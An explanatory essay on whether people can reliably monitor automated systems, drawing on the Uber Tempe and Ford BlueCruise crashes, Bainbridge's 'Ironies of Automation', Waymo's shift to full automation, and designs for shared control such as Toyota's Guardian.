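# Human distraction and the case against relying on people to monitor automation

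## What monitoring asks of a person, and the argument against relying on it

Monitoring means watching an automated system work, noticing when it fails, and stepping in. Airline pilots monitor autopilots, control-room operators monitor chemical plants, and drivers of many newer cars monitor software that steers and brakes for them. Engineers often rely on human monitors to make an imperfect machine safe enough to use. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have doubted for decades that people can monitor dependably, because people are easily distracted and struggle to keep their attention on equipment that rarely goes wrong. Some conclude that machines should run without a human monitor, while others conclude that people should keep doing part of the work so that their attention stays on it.

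### Two people watching cars

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car was driving itself around a fixed route in Tempe, Arizona, with one employee behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong. She had completed the route 73 times with the car in autonomous mode. At 9:58 p.m. the car struck and killed a woman walking a bicycle across the road.

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the trip from video, vehicle data and phone records. The operator's phone streamed a television show throughout, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. About six seconds before impact, she looked down again for five seconds. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian.

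Uber asked its operators to watch both the road and the driving system, keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, log unusual events on a tablet, and take control in an emergency. Until about five months before the crash, two people had shared this work. To take control in an emergency, an operator has to look, notice, understand, decide and act. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. The operator had to complete all five steps in those 1.9 seconds. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have managed it.

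Understanding a situation is harder for a monitor than for a driver. A driver who sees a pedestrian in the road brakes, but a monitor also has to judge whether the car is about to brake by itself. When the machine usually works, waiting usually turns out fine. In Tempe the car also waited, because Uber's engineers had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second, partly to let the operator take over.

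The Uber car was a prototype that its makers knew would sometimes fail. Ford's BlueCruise, a hands-free system that steers and controls speed on highways, is closer to a machine that nearly always works. Dnistran's *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* reports that customers covered that distance in five years. The figure leaves out how often drivers had to correct the car, so it is weak evidence of how well they monitored it. In February 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda in San Antonio at 74 mph, killing the Honda's driver. A witness ahead of the Ford told NTSB investigators that she had come upon the same unlit Honda and changed lanes.

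Jalopnik's *Drivers Behind The Wheel Of Two Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes* uses NTSB documents to describe the last seconds before the first crash. The Ford's driver was looking at the centre screen, where he had been searching for a charging station. The car had alerted him twice in the preceding half minute, and its camera caught two brief glances at the road, 3.6 and 1.6 seconds before impact, but he never braked. He did look, in a sense, so one of the later steps failed. The record doesn't establish which, and he may have been drowsy. Eight days later another BlueCruise car hit stopped vehicles in Philadelphia and killed two people. That driver was drunk, so the case is much weaker evidence about monitoring itself.

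The NTSB (2026) found no braking or steering by the driver or the system before either crash. Ford responded that investigators had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise, according to *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026). Even if that is true, the problem remains, because the driver was always responsible for hazards the system could not handle.

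### Three kinds of distraction

A person is distracted when something draws their attention away from the task at hand. Visual distraction takes their eyes off the task, as the phone did in Tempe. Manual distraction takes their hands off it, as when a driver holds a cup. Cognitive distraction takes their mind off it, as when a driver faces the road but is thinking about an argument at work. Many everyday distractions combine these types, and typing a destination into a touchscreen involves all three.

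Different kinds of distraction damage different parts of the monitor's job. A person with full hands may notice a hazard promptly but act on it late, while a person whose mind is elsewhere may look straight at the hazard and not take it in, which an observer will find hard to detect. A person can monitor well and still glance away from the road, as ordinary drivers do all the time to check mirrors, signs and radios. The danger depends on how long the glance lasts and what happens during it. On an earlier pass along the street where the crash later happened, the Tempe operator looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

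### Who has to watch

How closely a person must watch a car depends on its level of automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard usually used, defines six levels. At Level 0 the driver does everything, perhaps with warnings or momentary emergency braking. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, and at Level 2, partial driving automation, it does both. At both levels the driver must still watch the road and supervise the system throughout. BlueCruise is a Level 2 system. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under set conditions, and the person may stop watching but must respond when the system signals that it needs help or when something on the car obviously breaks. At Level 4 the system also handles its own failures within its operating limits, so nobody has to watch. Level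 5, which SAE calls "full driving automation," removes those limits. The distinction between Levels 3 and 4 matters most for the dispute over monitors, because Level 4 is the first level that doesn't rely on a human backup.

SAE distinguishes monitoring from "receptivity", which is what it asks of the person at Level 3. Someone can hear a fire alarm, for example, without watching it. The distinction is sound, but receptivity helps only with failures that the machine detects or that are obvious.

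Drivers may not know which of these jobs they have taken on. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) looked at how car users, manufacturers and policymakers use the SAE scale. It found that the scale is still the most common one, but that there is a gap between the clarity it offers and what those groups understand.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic argument against relying on people to monitor automation comes from Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who wrote mainly about industrial plants. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and inefficient and tries to remove the operator from the system. But the designer can automate only what they know how to specify. The operator has to do the rest, including watching for failures that nobody foresaw, so a person judged too unreliable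 for routine work is responsible when the worst failures happen. Bainbridge added that designers also make errors, so removing the operator does not eliminate human error.

Lisanne Bainbridge thought the job that automation leaves to people was so bad partly because it demands sustained attention. Citing Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can do the watching instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

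Her other reason is that even a fully attentive person cannot check a computer's decisions in real time. A company installs the computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person does, working faster, with more variables and more exact criteria. The company then asks a person to check those decisions, which Bainbridge called an impossible task. At best the person can judge whether the results look acceptable, and it is unclear why human judgement should be good enough to overrule a decision it was not good enough to make.

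These two problems call for different remedies. The Tempe crash involved only attention. The car never correctly classified the pedestrian, but an ordinary person looking through the windscreen would probably have seen her. An alert monitor solves that case, but does not help much when the person cannot work out the right answer, such as when an automated controller balances dozens of flows in a refinery and a poor setting looks just like a good one.

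She also noted that operators who only watch lose the manual skill they need when they have to take over. In a 2017 tribute that reuses her title, *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch counted about 1,800 scholarly works that had cited her paper by November 2016. Her paper is five pages long and reports no experiment, so its credibility depends on whether the facts it takes from other work are correct.

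### The argument in steps

Stripped of its examples, the argument runs as follows.

1. Automated systems still fail, sometimes in ways their designers did not foresee.
2. To catch such a failure in time, a person must be paying attention when it happens. Nobody knows beforehand when that will be, so the person must pay attention more or less continuously.
3. People cannot supply that attention dependably.
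4. Designers should therefore not count a human monitor as a full safeguard.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step. The second is weaker than it looks because it depends on how quickly the person must act. Bainbridge herself accepted manual shutdown for processes that can keep running for several minutes while the operator works out what is wrong. In those cases, an occasional check or a working alarm may be enough. Cars at highway speed don't allow that much time. The third step is an empirical claim about people.

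The word "full" in the fourth step matters because a monitor who has relaxed may still catch some failures. If a system fails *f* times in 10,000 hours and the monitor catches a share *p* of the failures, *f* × (1 − *p*) get through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system fails ten times and the monitor catches 90% of the failures, so one gets through. If engineers then make the system ten times more reliable, it fails once, and a monitor who still catches 90% lets 0.1 failures through. A monitor who has relaxed and catches only half lets 0.5 through. That is still better than the 1 that would get through with no monitor, but a safety plan that assumed 90% would understate the number of uncaught failures by a factor of five. The NTSB report cites research in which people detected failures less well when failures were rare, so the worry has some empirical support. The argument shows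 that designers overrate monitors, but not that monitors are worthless.

### Two senses of "expect"

Saying that a company "expected" its operators to pay attention can mean that it predicted they would or that it required them to. SAE's levels are based on what is required. Under the standard, a person's role is the one the design calls for, whatever the person actually does, so a driver who ignores the road still has the role of driver. A safety calculation needs a prediction of whether people will actually pay attention.

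Uber banned its operators from using phones at the wheel and could dismiss them for it. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking the ban, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Supervisors rarely looked at the in-car video, and usually only after someone had reported a problem, so the true number may well have been higher. Anyone who used those records to make a prediction would have expected some operators to look at their phones.

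The NTSB's report uses both senses. It states that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and it names the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause of the crash. Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that loss of vigilance was inevitable after so many routine runs, and finds it inexplicable that the report put the operator first. "Inevitable" seems too strong, because Uber checked its videos too seldom for anyone to know how many operators kept watching. The operator also chose to stream a show, which the NTSB called deliberate. But Green has a point about the purpose of the investigation. Under its own rules, the board investigates to prevent the next accident, not to assign fault, and for that purpose a prediction of what operators will do is more useful than a finding that one of them broke a rule. The report did go some way towards this by listing Uber's lack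 of measures against automation complacency (checking a system less than its real failure rate warrants) among the contributing factors.

A demand also has to be one that people can meet. Anybody can leave a phone in a bag, but people may not be able to stay alert through a long stretch of uneventful driving. Uber required a break only after four and a half hours at the wheel, nine times Bainbridge's half hour, although there is more to look at on a city street than on the displays she had in mind.

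### What the argument leaves open

Suppose the fourth step is right and a human monitor is not a full safeguard. Nothing follows yet about what to build instead.

The argument against relying on monitors supports full automation only if the machine alone is good enough. In Tempe, removing the operator would have left a car that could not identify what was in front of it. In the invented example above, removing a monitor who catches half the failures doubles the number that get through, unless the change makes a better safeguard possible. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. People may also contribute in ways that no one records. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, argue that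 systems mostly work because people adapt to gaps in the design, as when operating-room staff reconfigured new monitoring equipment before each procedure to make it usable. A machine on its own would have to cover those gaps too.

Active engagement, where the person keeps part of the task and the machine assists, warns or corrects, works only if an engaged person performs better than one who just watches. Strauch cites some early support for this, an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people controlling a system by hand detected its failures better than people monitoring an automated one. But Bainbridge cites work by Ephrath and Young in which manual control gave better overall performance on a single control loop, while an autopilot gave better performance in a complex cockpit simulator. People also make mistakes in the work they are given back, so better failure detection is not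 enough by itself.

In the Tempe crash, the Volvo that Uber had converted had automatic emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking active, and the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. Supporters of full automation can point out that a machine would have caught what the person missed, but supporters of active engagement can answer that Volvo sold the braking system as a backup for a person who was driving.

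Choosing between the two conclusions therefore depends on several questions of fact:

- How much do distraction and switching between tasks raise error rates? If only slightly, the third step loses much of its force.
- Can people keep watching when little happens, and for how long?
- Does monitoring get worse as the machine gets more reliable, and by enough to cancel the gain?
- Can a person who has only been watching take back control in the time available?
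- Can alarms, driver cameras or changes to the task keep a monitor attentive? If they can, there is less reason to adopt either conclusion.
- Are systems without a human monitor in fact safer than systems with one?
- Do findings from roads, cockpits and control rooms hold for people who oversee AI systems, where Bainbridge's problem of checking a better decision-maker may weigh more than lapses of attention?

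## The case for removing the human monitor

Google's self-driving project, which became the company Waymo in 2016, is the best-known case of engineers switching to full automation. They first built a car for people to supervise, but gave it up after seeing how poorly people supervised it.

### Google's commuters

In autumn 2012 the project lent Lexus cars to Google employees from other teams. According to Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), the volunteers drove manually onto the freeway, settled into one lane and switched the system on. They had signed forms promising to pay attention the whole time, and they knew a camera was filming them. They all said the car made their commute less stressful, and one woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner when she got home. But one volunteer turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop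 to charge his phone.

John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, gave more details in a speech (Waymo, 2019). The team had planned to sell a hands-off motorway system, called "AutoPilot" internally, and had warned testers that anyone who broke the rules would lose the car. Krafcik showed videos of one tester texting and another applying make-up. A third tester had fallen asleep at 90 km/h, and that video ended the project after a few weeks of testing.

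In his 2015 TED talk *How a driverless car sees the road*, Chris Urmson, then head of Google's driverless car project, concluded that "the better the technology gets, the less reliable the driver is going to get." The team decided to build a car that would never need its occupant to take over. Astro Teller, who ran the research division Google X, said the team had wrongly assumed that people were a reliable backup. In Scientific American's *Why Some of Google's Coolest Projects Flop Badly*, he explains that the only way to make this "hyper-clear" to themselves was to build a car without a steering wheel or pedals.

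All of these accounts come from a company that was promoting driverless cars, and they differ on details. Krafcik dated the trial to early 2013 and spoke of dozens of testers, while Urmson spoke of 100. None of the accounts includes the share of testers who stopped watching or any case of a tester missing a failure. The trial still shows that some people will stop watching despite a signed promise, a camera and a threatened penalty, and even a small share matters for a product with many thousands of users. Teller said that the cars "performed flawlessly", as Computerworld reported, so the trial can't show how well the testers would have caught a mistake. He also thought that the abandoned system could probably have made a lot of money, according to the Hartford Business Journal, which makes it less likely that the safety worry was only a sales pitch.

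### Taking turns at the wheel

Hod Lipson, a mechanical engineer at Columbia University, and the technology writer Melba Kurman drew a general rule from Google's experience. In Nautilus' *Your Robot Car Should Ignore You*, they write that "humans and robots should not take turns at the wheel." They accept that surgeons do excellent work with robotic arms, and they think a person and software could share the driving too if each had clear, constant duties. They object to having software drive until something unexpected happens and a beep calls the person back.

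Lipson and Kurman argue that people gladly hand over driving because it is tedious. Sharing the task with the car also splits the responsibility. One of them learned in naval officer training never to give a critical task to two people, because each may neglect it, assuming the other will do it. Drivers who have relaxed for months will also be out of practice when the car beeps for them to take over. Lipson and Kurman therefore reject the gradual route, in which carmakers add assistance features until the car drives itself, because drivers will stop paying attention before the car can drive without them.

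Lipson and Kurman's main evidence is a Virginia Tech study of 12 drivers on a test track. With lane-keeping software on, 58% of them watched a DVD at some point and 25% read. But the researchers had supplied the reading matter and entertainment, and had put a passenger in the car who was watching a DVD, so the study measured how people respond to temptation more than what they do on an ordinary trip. The argument from split responsibility also covers fewer cases than Lipson and Kurman suggest. It doesn't apply to a driver who steers throughout, with software that brakes only in an emergency, because that driver never takes turns with the machine. A supporter of active engagement could therefore accept most of what they say about handovers.

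### How a monitor can make the machine worse

The case for removing human monitors depends on the claim that they do harm, since there would be no harm in keeping monitors who merely failed to help. The argument is that a half-attentive monitor gives false assurance, which lets a company release weaker automation.

This can happen under ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electronic faults. Engineers rate each hazard for how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how easily a person could control it. Together the ratings set an integrity level from A to D, and a higher level requires more rigorous development. The thesis *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (Mohan, 2018) reproduces the scheme, in which a hazard in the top classes for severity and exposure gets level D if it is hard to control but only level B if it is easy to control.

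Counting on the driver in the rating is reasonable in principle, since a driver who can steer out of trouble does lower the risk. The rating is wrong when engineers assume an alert driver and the real one is asleep. Engineers could fix this without removing the driver, by rating the hazard as if no one were watching. So the argument supports designing the machine as though it had no monitor, which is a weaker conclusion than removing the monitor. Supporters of full automation can reply that companies under pressure to ship will keep relying on a human monitor for as long as there is one. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking in Tempe is an example.

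Without a human monitor, the machine has to detect its own faults. This work is easy to underestimate because drivers catch faults that no engineer assigned to them, such as a soft brake pedal. *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving* (2019), by Mohan and two colleagues, proposes that engineers go through each subsystem and identify what the driver currently checks. Something else must then take over the driver's checks for hidden faults.

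As Bainbridge argued, engineers need an automatic response to the fastest failures whether or not a person is monitoring. Stephen Casner, a NASA psychologist, says in Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot’s Limits* that a driver has one second to react when something appears in front of the car, while an airline pilot usually has minutes. If the machine handles the fast failures, the monitor is left with only the slow ones, and a machine that detects a slow failure usually has time to stop.

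### What counts as a safe state

A safe state is one that a system can reach after a fault and remain in without unacceptable risk. For road vehicles, engineers call this a "minimal risk condition". BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from the British standards body, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder, brake gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged front lidar, the laser sensor that measures distances, might stop where it is.

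In an industrial plant, the equivalent is usually a shutdown. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. This is harder in a nuclear reactor. The protection system can drop the control rods and stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel goes on producing heat, so the cooling has to keep running. An aircraft in flight cannot stop at all, so it has to be what engineers call "fail-degraded", meaning that after a fault it still does its job safely, but less well.

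A minimal risk condition may not be safe, because its risk may still exceed the accepted threshold (*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, 2026). For example, a car that stops in a motorway lane in fog may be in great danger even if it could do no better. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) therefore distinguishes the condition an automated system can reach from the one people should expect it to reach given the vehicle and its surroundings, regardless of the state of the automation. Without this distinction, a manufacturer could call any stop a success. A Level 4 system that cannot reach the expected condition has failed, even if it did everything it could.

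Detecting failures is the weaker part of the scheme. The international standard for these manoeuvres (ISO, 2024) covers how a vehicle should stop but not how it should detect a failure and decide to stop, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the causes. Noticing failures was the human monitor's job, and without a monitor, a car that doesn't detect that it has misread the road will not pull over.

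### Musk's claim that intervention lowers safety

In the *Elon Musk* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast on 12 April 2019, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said he would be shocked if it took beyond the following year before "having a human intervene will decrease safety." He compared drivers to the operators who once moved lifts with a lever. He said automatic lifts are much safer and that letting someone work the lever would now be dangerous.

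He said that checking the driver's attention makes sense while the system is "at or below a human level reliability", but stops helping much once the system is dramatically better. He thought the system might need to be 200 or 300% safer than a person, and that companies would have to prove this mostly with crash data, because deaths are too rare to give firm statistics.

Musk moved between two claims in the interview. The first, that a person adds almost nothing to a very reliable machine, follows easily if there are few failures for the person to catch. The second and stronger claim, that the person does harm, is true only if people spoil good decisions more often than they correct bad ones. A sleeping driver who never touches the controls does neither, so the evidence of inattention from Google's trial doesn't support this claim. Musk would need evidence of people grabbing the wheel when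 the car was right. The comparison with a lift also makes the problem look easier than it is, because a lift runs in a closed shaft and can nearly always stop without endangering anyone else.

His date was wrong. In 2024 Tesla was still suspending drivers' access to its partial automation for a week when they received too many warnings, according to The Irish Times' *The very human problem with not-quite-self-driving cars*. The missed date doesn't refute the conditional claim, but it is a reason to distrust a company's own estimate of when the condition will be met.

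### Situations nobody designed for

Critics of full automation worry most about events that no engineer foresaw. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons why a car might have to stop itself, and one of its three categories is "unexpected, unconsidered by design".

Urmson replies that a car can handle a strange situation without understanding it. When one of Google's cars came across a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck in circles on the road, it slowed down and drove on safely. Urmson argues that full automation has an advantage here, because drivers will not tolerate an assistance system that brakes on a suspicion, while a self-driving car can slow down and get a better look. Teller pointed to the need for experience, telling Fox Business in *4 Lessons From Astro Teller, Google's "Moonshot Factory" Captain* that nobody could list the 10,000 or so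 things a safe car must handle without going out on the road.

Slowing and stopping work well for a duck, but they can be the wrong response in an emergency. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of driverless cars that stopped in bad places. In Austin in 2026, one blocked an ambulance until first responders moved the car by hand. The ambulance was on its way to a shooting that killed three people. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time and blocked the narrow streets of one neighbourhood. The collection has no count of miles driven, so it cannot show how common such stops are. But the San Francisco case shows that ten copies of the same software can fail at the same moment, which ten distracted drivers will rarely do.

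Companies deal with these cases partly by bringing people back as remote operators. Kröger and Brettin conclude that outside help looks indispensable at least while such cars are being introduced, and they report that the ISO standard requires human involvement before a stopped car sets off again. The qualifications they list for a remote operator include constant attention to monotonous signals, which supporters of full automation think people cannot give. The job is still easier than the one in Tempe, because the car has usually stopped before the operator has to decide anything. A lapse then tends to cause a delay of minutes, which can still matter, as it did in Austin.

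### Designers' own mistakes

Bainbridge's point that designers also make mistakes matters more when nobody is there to catch them. The usual engineering answer is redundancy. In the same 2019 interview, Musk described a Tesla computer with two complete systems, either of which could keep working if a bolt went through the other. This protects against broken hardware, but the second system was a duplicate of the first, so a software mistake would be in both. As Mohan explains, ISO 26262 lets engineers meet a strict requirement with two parts that each meet a less strict one, but only if the parts are sufficiently independent. A human monitor is unreliable but fails for different reasons than the software. Anyone who removes the monitor has to find that independence elsewhere, for instance in a separate braking system built by another team.

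Supporters of full automation fairly reply that engineers can correct a design error once and send the correction to every car, while no update will make all drivers pay attention. But the correction can't help people the error has already harmed. A Waymo executive similarly told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), that a physical machine has no "refresh" button and can't undo the consequences of its mistakes.

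### The years before the machine is good enough

Even if full automation is the right goal, people have to drive in the meantime. In 2017 Waymo's test cars in California recorded 0.178 disengagements per 1,000 miles. A disengagement occurs when the technology fails or safety requires the test driver to take over. Mohan sets this rate against the roughly 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drove in 2016. At Waymo's rate, that distance would have produced about 570 million disengagements. Most would not have ended in a crash, but the figure shows how far an impressive prototype was from replacing every driver.

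It also shows that Waymo relied on human monitors to develop a car that would not need them. Waymo could select and train its test drivers, unlike its customers, but the operator in Tempe was also employed by the company testing the car. By August 2026 Waymo's cars had covered 200 million miles autonomously, so robotaxis in some cities already work without a human monitor. Private cars are much further behind. Kröger and Brettin cite a forecast that only a few per cent of those sold in 2035 will be capable of Level 4.

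Google chose to wait for a self-driving car instead of selling its highway system. But even an imperfect aid can prevent crashes. Urmson himself estimated that automatic braking that avoided half of drivers' accidents would save about 17,000 American lives a year. He thought such systems could be "incredibly valuable" in the interim, though he did not think that gradually improving them would produce a self-driving car. Mikael Ljung Aust, a driver-behaviour specialist at Volvo, and several other safety experts quoted in The Irish Times would have the driver do more of the steering, with the automation guiding gently in the background.

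## The case for keeping people actively engaged

Supporters of active engagement and supporters of full automation both start from evidence that people who only watch a machine lose track of what it is doing. Supporters of engagement blame the job of watching more than the people who do it, and they want designers to change the job.

### Norman's silent autopilots

Don Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, made an early version of the argument in *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989). He wrote the paper for a Royal Society meeting, and the society's journal published it in 1990. Drawing on three aviation cases, he argued that poor feedback and interaction caused the trouble that others blamed on "overautomation".

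In 1985 a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The autopilot corrected for the pull to the right until it reached its limit. The plane then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. In a case a captain reported in 1987, a flight engineer saw the fuel level dropping in a tank that should not have been in use. This led the captain to look around the cockpit, and he noticed that the control wheel was cocked to the right. Fuel was pouring out of one wing, and the autopilot had been quietly correcting for the lost weight.

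The third case involved no automation. In 1979 the first officer of a commuter plane told the captain that they were approaching too low, and got no answer. The captain, who was also president of the airline, rarely answered, so the first officer didn't realise that the captain was incapacitated. The plane crashed on Cape Cod. When captains in a United Airlines simulator study pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach, 25% of the aircraft hit the ground. Norman concluded that automation itself can't be the cause of people falling out of the loop (no longer knowing enough about what is going on to take over), because it also happens without automation.

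He then imagined a captain handing the plane to the first officer instead of the autopilot. A first officer who had to turn the wheel further and further would probably say, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the captain would start looking for the reason. The autopilot turned the same wheel without alerting the pilots. They could have seen it turning, but that cue is easy to miss. When Norman took part in an informal simulator rerun of the fuel leak, the second officer missed it despite having read the accident report.

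Three cases can't show how many accidents better feedback would prevent, and the Cape Cod crash fits the thought experiment poorly because the silent partner was human. The remedy was also hard to build. Norman thought any competent programmer could make an autopilot report one particular problem, such as a growing correction, but nobody knew how to make it detect anomalies in general and report them without becoming a nuisance. He therefore wanted automation that was either less intelligent or more so, and called the existing systems "not powerful enough".

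Better feedback still leaves people monitoring the machine. Norman went further in a 2014 keynote, *The Human Side of Automation*, urging designers to "aim for collaboration, not supervision." He suggested that the driver decide where to go, where to turn and how fast to travel, while the machine works out exactly how much to steer, brake and accelerate. A long motorway journey requires few such decisions, so it is not obvious that this would keep a driver alert. In the same talk, Norman called himself a fan of completely automated cars. He wanted collaboration for the years before they arrive, so his support for both is less contradictory than it first appears.

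### Advice and control

Norman returned to cars with Stephen Casner, the NASA psychologist, and Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist who had studied how ship and aircraft crews work together. *The challenges of partially automated driving* (Casner, Hutchins and Norman, 2016) contrasts automation that advises a driver who stays in charge with automation that takes control of the car.

A driver using a satnav still steers and can ignore a bad instruction, but may also stop paying attention to the surroundings and follow it anyway. Casner and his co-authors cite a BBC report about a man who followed his satnav to the edge of a cliff. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, mention a review of 158 errors linked to GPS devices, 28% of which involved a death. Because the review covers only errors, it can't show how often satnavs mislead people,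 but it does show that steering the car doesn't guarantee good judgement.

Collision warnings also leave the driver in charge, but they are hard to time. If the car warns early, many of its warnings will be false alarms, and drivers learn to ignore them. If it warns only when a collision is nearly certain, the driver may have too little time to act.

If automation fails while it is driving, the driver has to notice the failure and work out what to do. In a summary of the joint paper, Norman (2016) says this takes ten seconds or more, and a car at 60 mph covers about 900 feet in ten seconds.

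Both kinds of system can make people inattentive. The argument for systems that only advise is that a driver who gets no warning, or a wrong one, is already driving, whereas nobody may be steering if a lane-centring system quits without warning.

One of the paper's examples later needed correction. The paper said that automation fought the crew of an Airbus A320 for control in 1988 and flew it into trees. John Lauber, a former member of the NTSB, pointed out that the captain had deliberately flown too low and too slowly at an air show. Norman says the correction leaves the paper's conclusions unchanged, which is fair for an argument about monitoring. But the crash shows that a fully engaged person can also cause an accident.

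### Why doing helps people understand

Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how operators keep track of complex systems, gave the usual explanation of why engagement should help. She defines situation awareness as perceiving what matters in the surroundings, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. De Winter and his co-authors illustrate it with a driver who sees that a sports car's wheels are turned, understands that it might pull out, and expects to have to brake. A person can fail at any of the three. The driver in San Antonio may have seen the stationary car without understanding that his own car would not stop for it.

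Researchers can test situation awareness by freezing a simulator and asking people what is around them. People who know the answers should respond faster when something fails, because they don't have to work out the situation first.

A driver who steers must keep predicting where the car will go, and sees or feels straight away when a prediction is wrong. Someone monitoring an automated car can watch the same road without making any predictions. Endsley and Kiris (1995) found that people with poor awareness were slower to decide after an automated navigation aid failed, and thought the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing. If they are right, a person needs to do only enough of the task to keep predicting and checking. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, accordingly looked at ways for a person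 and a machine to share a task, rather than leaving all of it to either.

Like Urmson at Google, Endsley thought people become less ready to take over as automation improves, and in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) she called this the "automation conundrum". Her advice, listed in *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), includes automating only where necessary, making the system's behaviour predictable and making it very obvious when control returns to the person. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) adds that turning active controllers into passive monitors is especially problematic when society still holds them responsible for the result. Drivers using partial automation are in this position.

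More manual work doesn't always increase awareness, though. De Winter and his co-authors cite studies in which automated driving improved awareness, apparently because motivated drivers had more attention to spare for the road. Supporters of engagement therefore need to work out which part of the task to give people, since just keeping them busy could make things worse.

### Two pairs of hands on one wheel

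A driver and a computer can trade control, by steering at different times, or share it, by steering at the same time. Lipson and Kurman objected only to trading control.

In the version called haptic shared control, a motor applies a guiding force to the steering wheel while the driver holds it. If the car drifts towards the left edge of its lane, the motor gently pushes the wheel to the right. The driver feels the push and can go along with it or resist it, for example to give a lorry on the right more room. The steering wheel stays connected to the road wheels, so the car follows the combined force of the driver and the motor. If the computer misreads the lane markings, the driver feels a push in the wrong direction and can resist at once.

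This is close to the continual feedback that Norman wanted. In the fuel leak, the autopilot turned a wheel that nobody was holding. A pilot with both hands on the wheel would probably have felt it turning long before anyone happened to look.

David Abbink, who defends shared control in the debate with de Winter, says its purpose is to keep drivers in the loop so that they catch the machine's errors. De Winter had earlier criticised shared control for improving little on ordinary driving. Both can be right, because a driver who normally steers no better with shared control may still do better when the system fails. The two agree at the end of their joint paper that shared control works better in moderately complex surroundings and traded control in simple ones. This is a large concession by Abbink, because carmakers design most partial automation for straight roads, where little is often happening.

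Some cars on sale offer a weaker form of sharing. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, calls lane centring "cooperative" if it stays on while the driver steers within the lane. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, classed the Ford and Nissan systems they studied as cooperative. The Tesla and General Motors systems switched their lane centring off when the driver steered. But drivers can still leave the steering to a cooperative system, such as BlueCruise, the hands-free system in the San Antonio crash.

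### Toyota's guardian and chauffeur

The Toyota Research Institute speech *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2019 CES* (2019) describes a project for each of the two main conclusions. Chauffeur would replace the driver, while Guardian lets the person drive and steps in when it predicts a crash.

Guardian's software continually calculates a "safety envelope", roughly the range of things the car can do at that moment without getting into danger. The driver feels fully in control when the car is well inside the envelope. As the car nears the edge, the software starts to nudge it back, blending its control with the driver's more than switching between them. Pratt compared this to a modern fighter jet, in which the pilot moves the stick and a computer turns that intention into movements that keep the plane stable.

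On a test track, Toyota had a car pull out from behind a row of parked vehicles, too late for the test car to stop. Guardian warned the driver, swerved into the next lane during a brief gap and then swerved back. In a reconstruction of a real motorway crash, it accelerated out of the way. Toyota chose these demonstrations, and Pratt gave no figures for how often Guardian failed or intervened wrongly.

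Toyota concentrated on Guardian because it thought Chauffeur would take much longer. Pratt asked how a machine would learn what a policeman means when he signals a car to stop at a green light. With Guardian, the driver interprets the signal. But Toyota also planned to fit Guardian to driverless shuttles, as a check on whatever software was driving them. If the two systems were independent, Guardian could replace some of the protection lost by removing the human monitor, which would make it useful to supporters of full automation too.

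### Keeping the monitor and checking on them

Many regulators and carmakers take the milder view that people can keep monitoring the automation if the car checks that they are paying attention. A camera follows the driver's face and eyes, or the steering wheel senses their hands. If the driver seems inattentive, the car gives increasingly insistent warnings and may eventually slow down or lock them out of the system.

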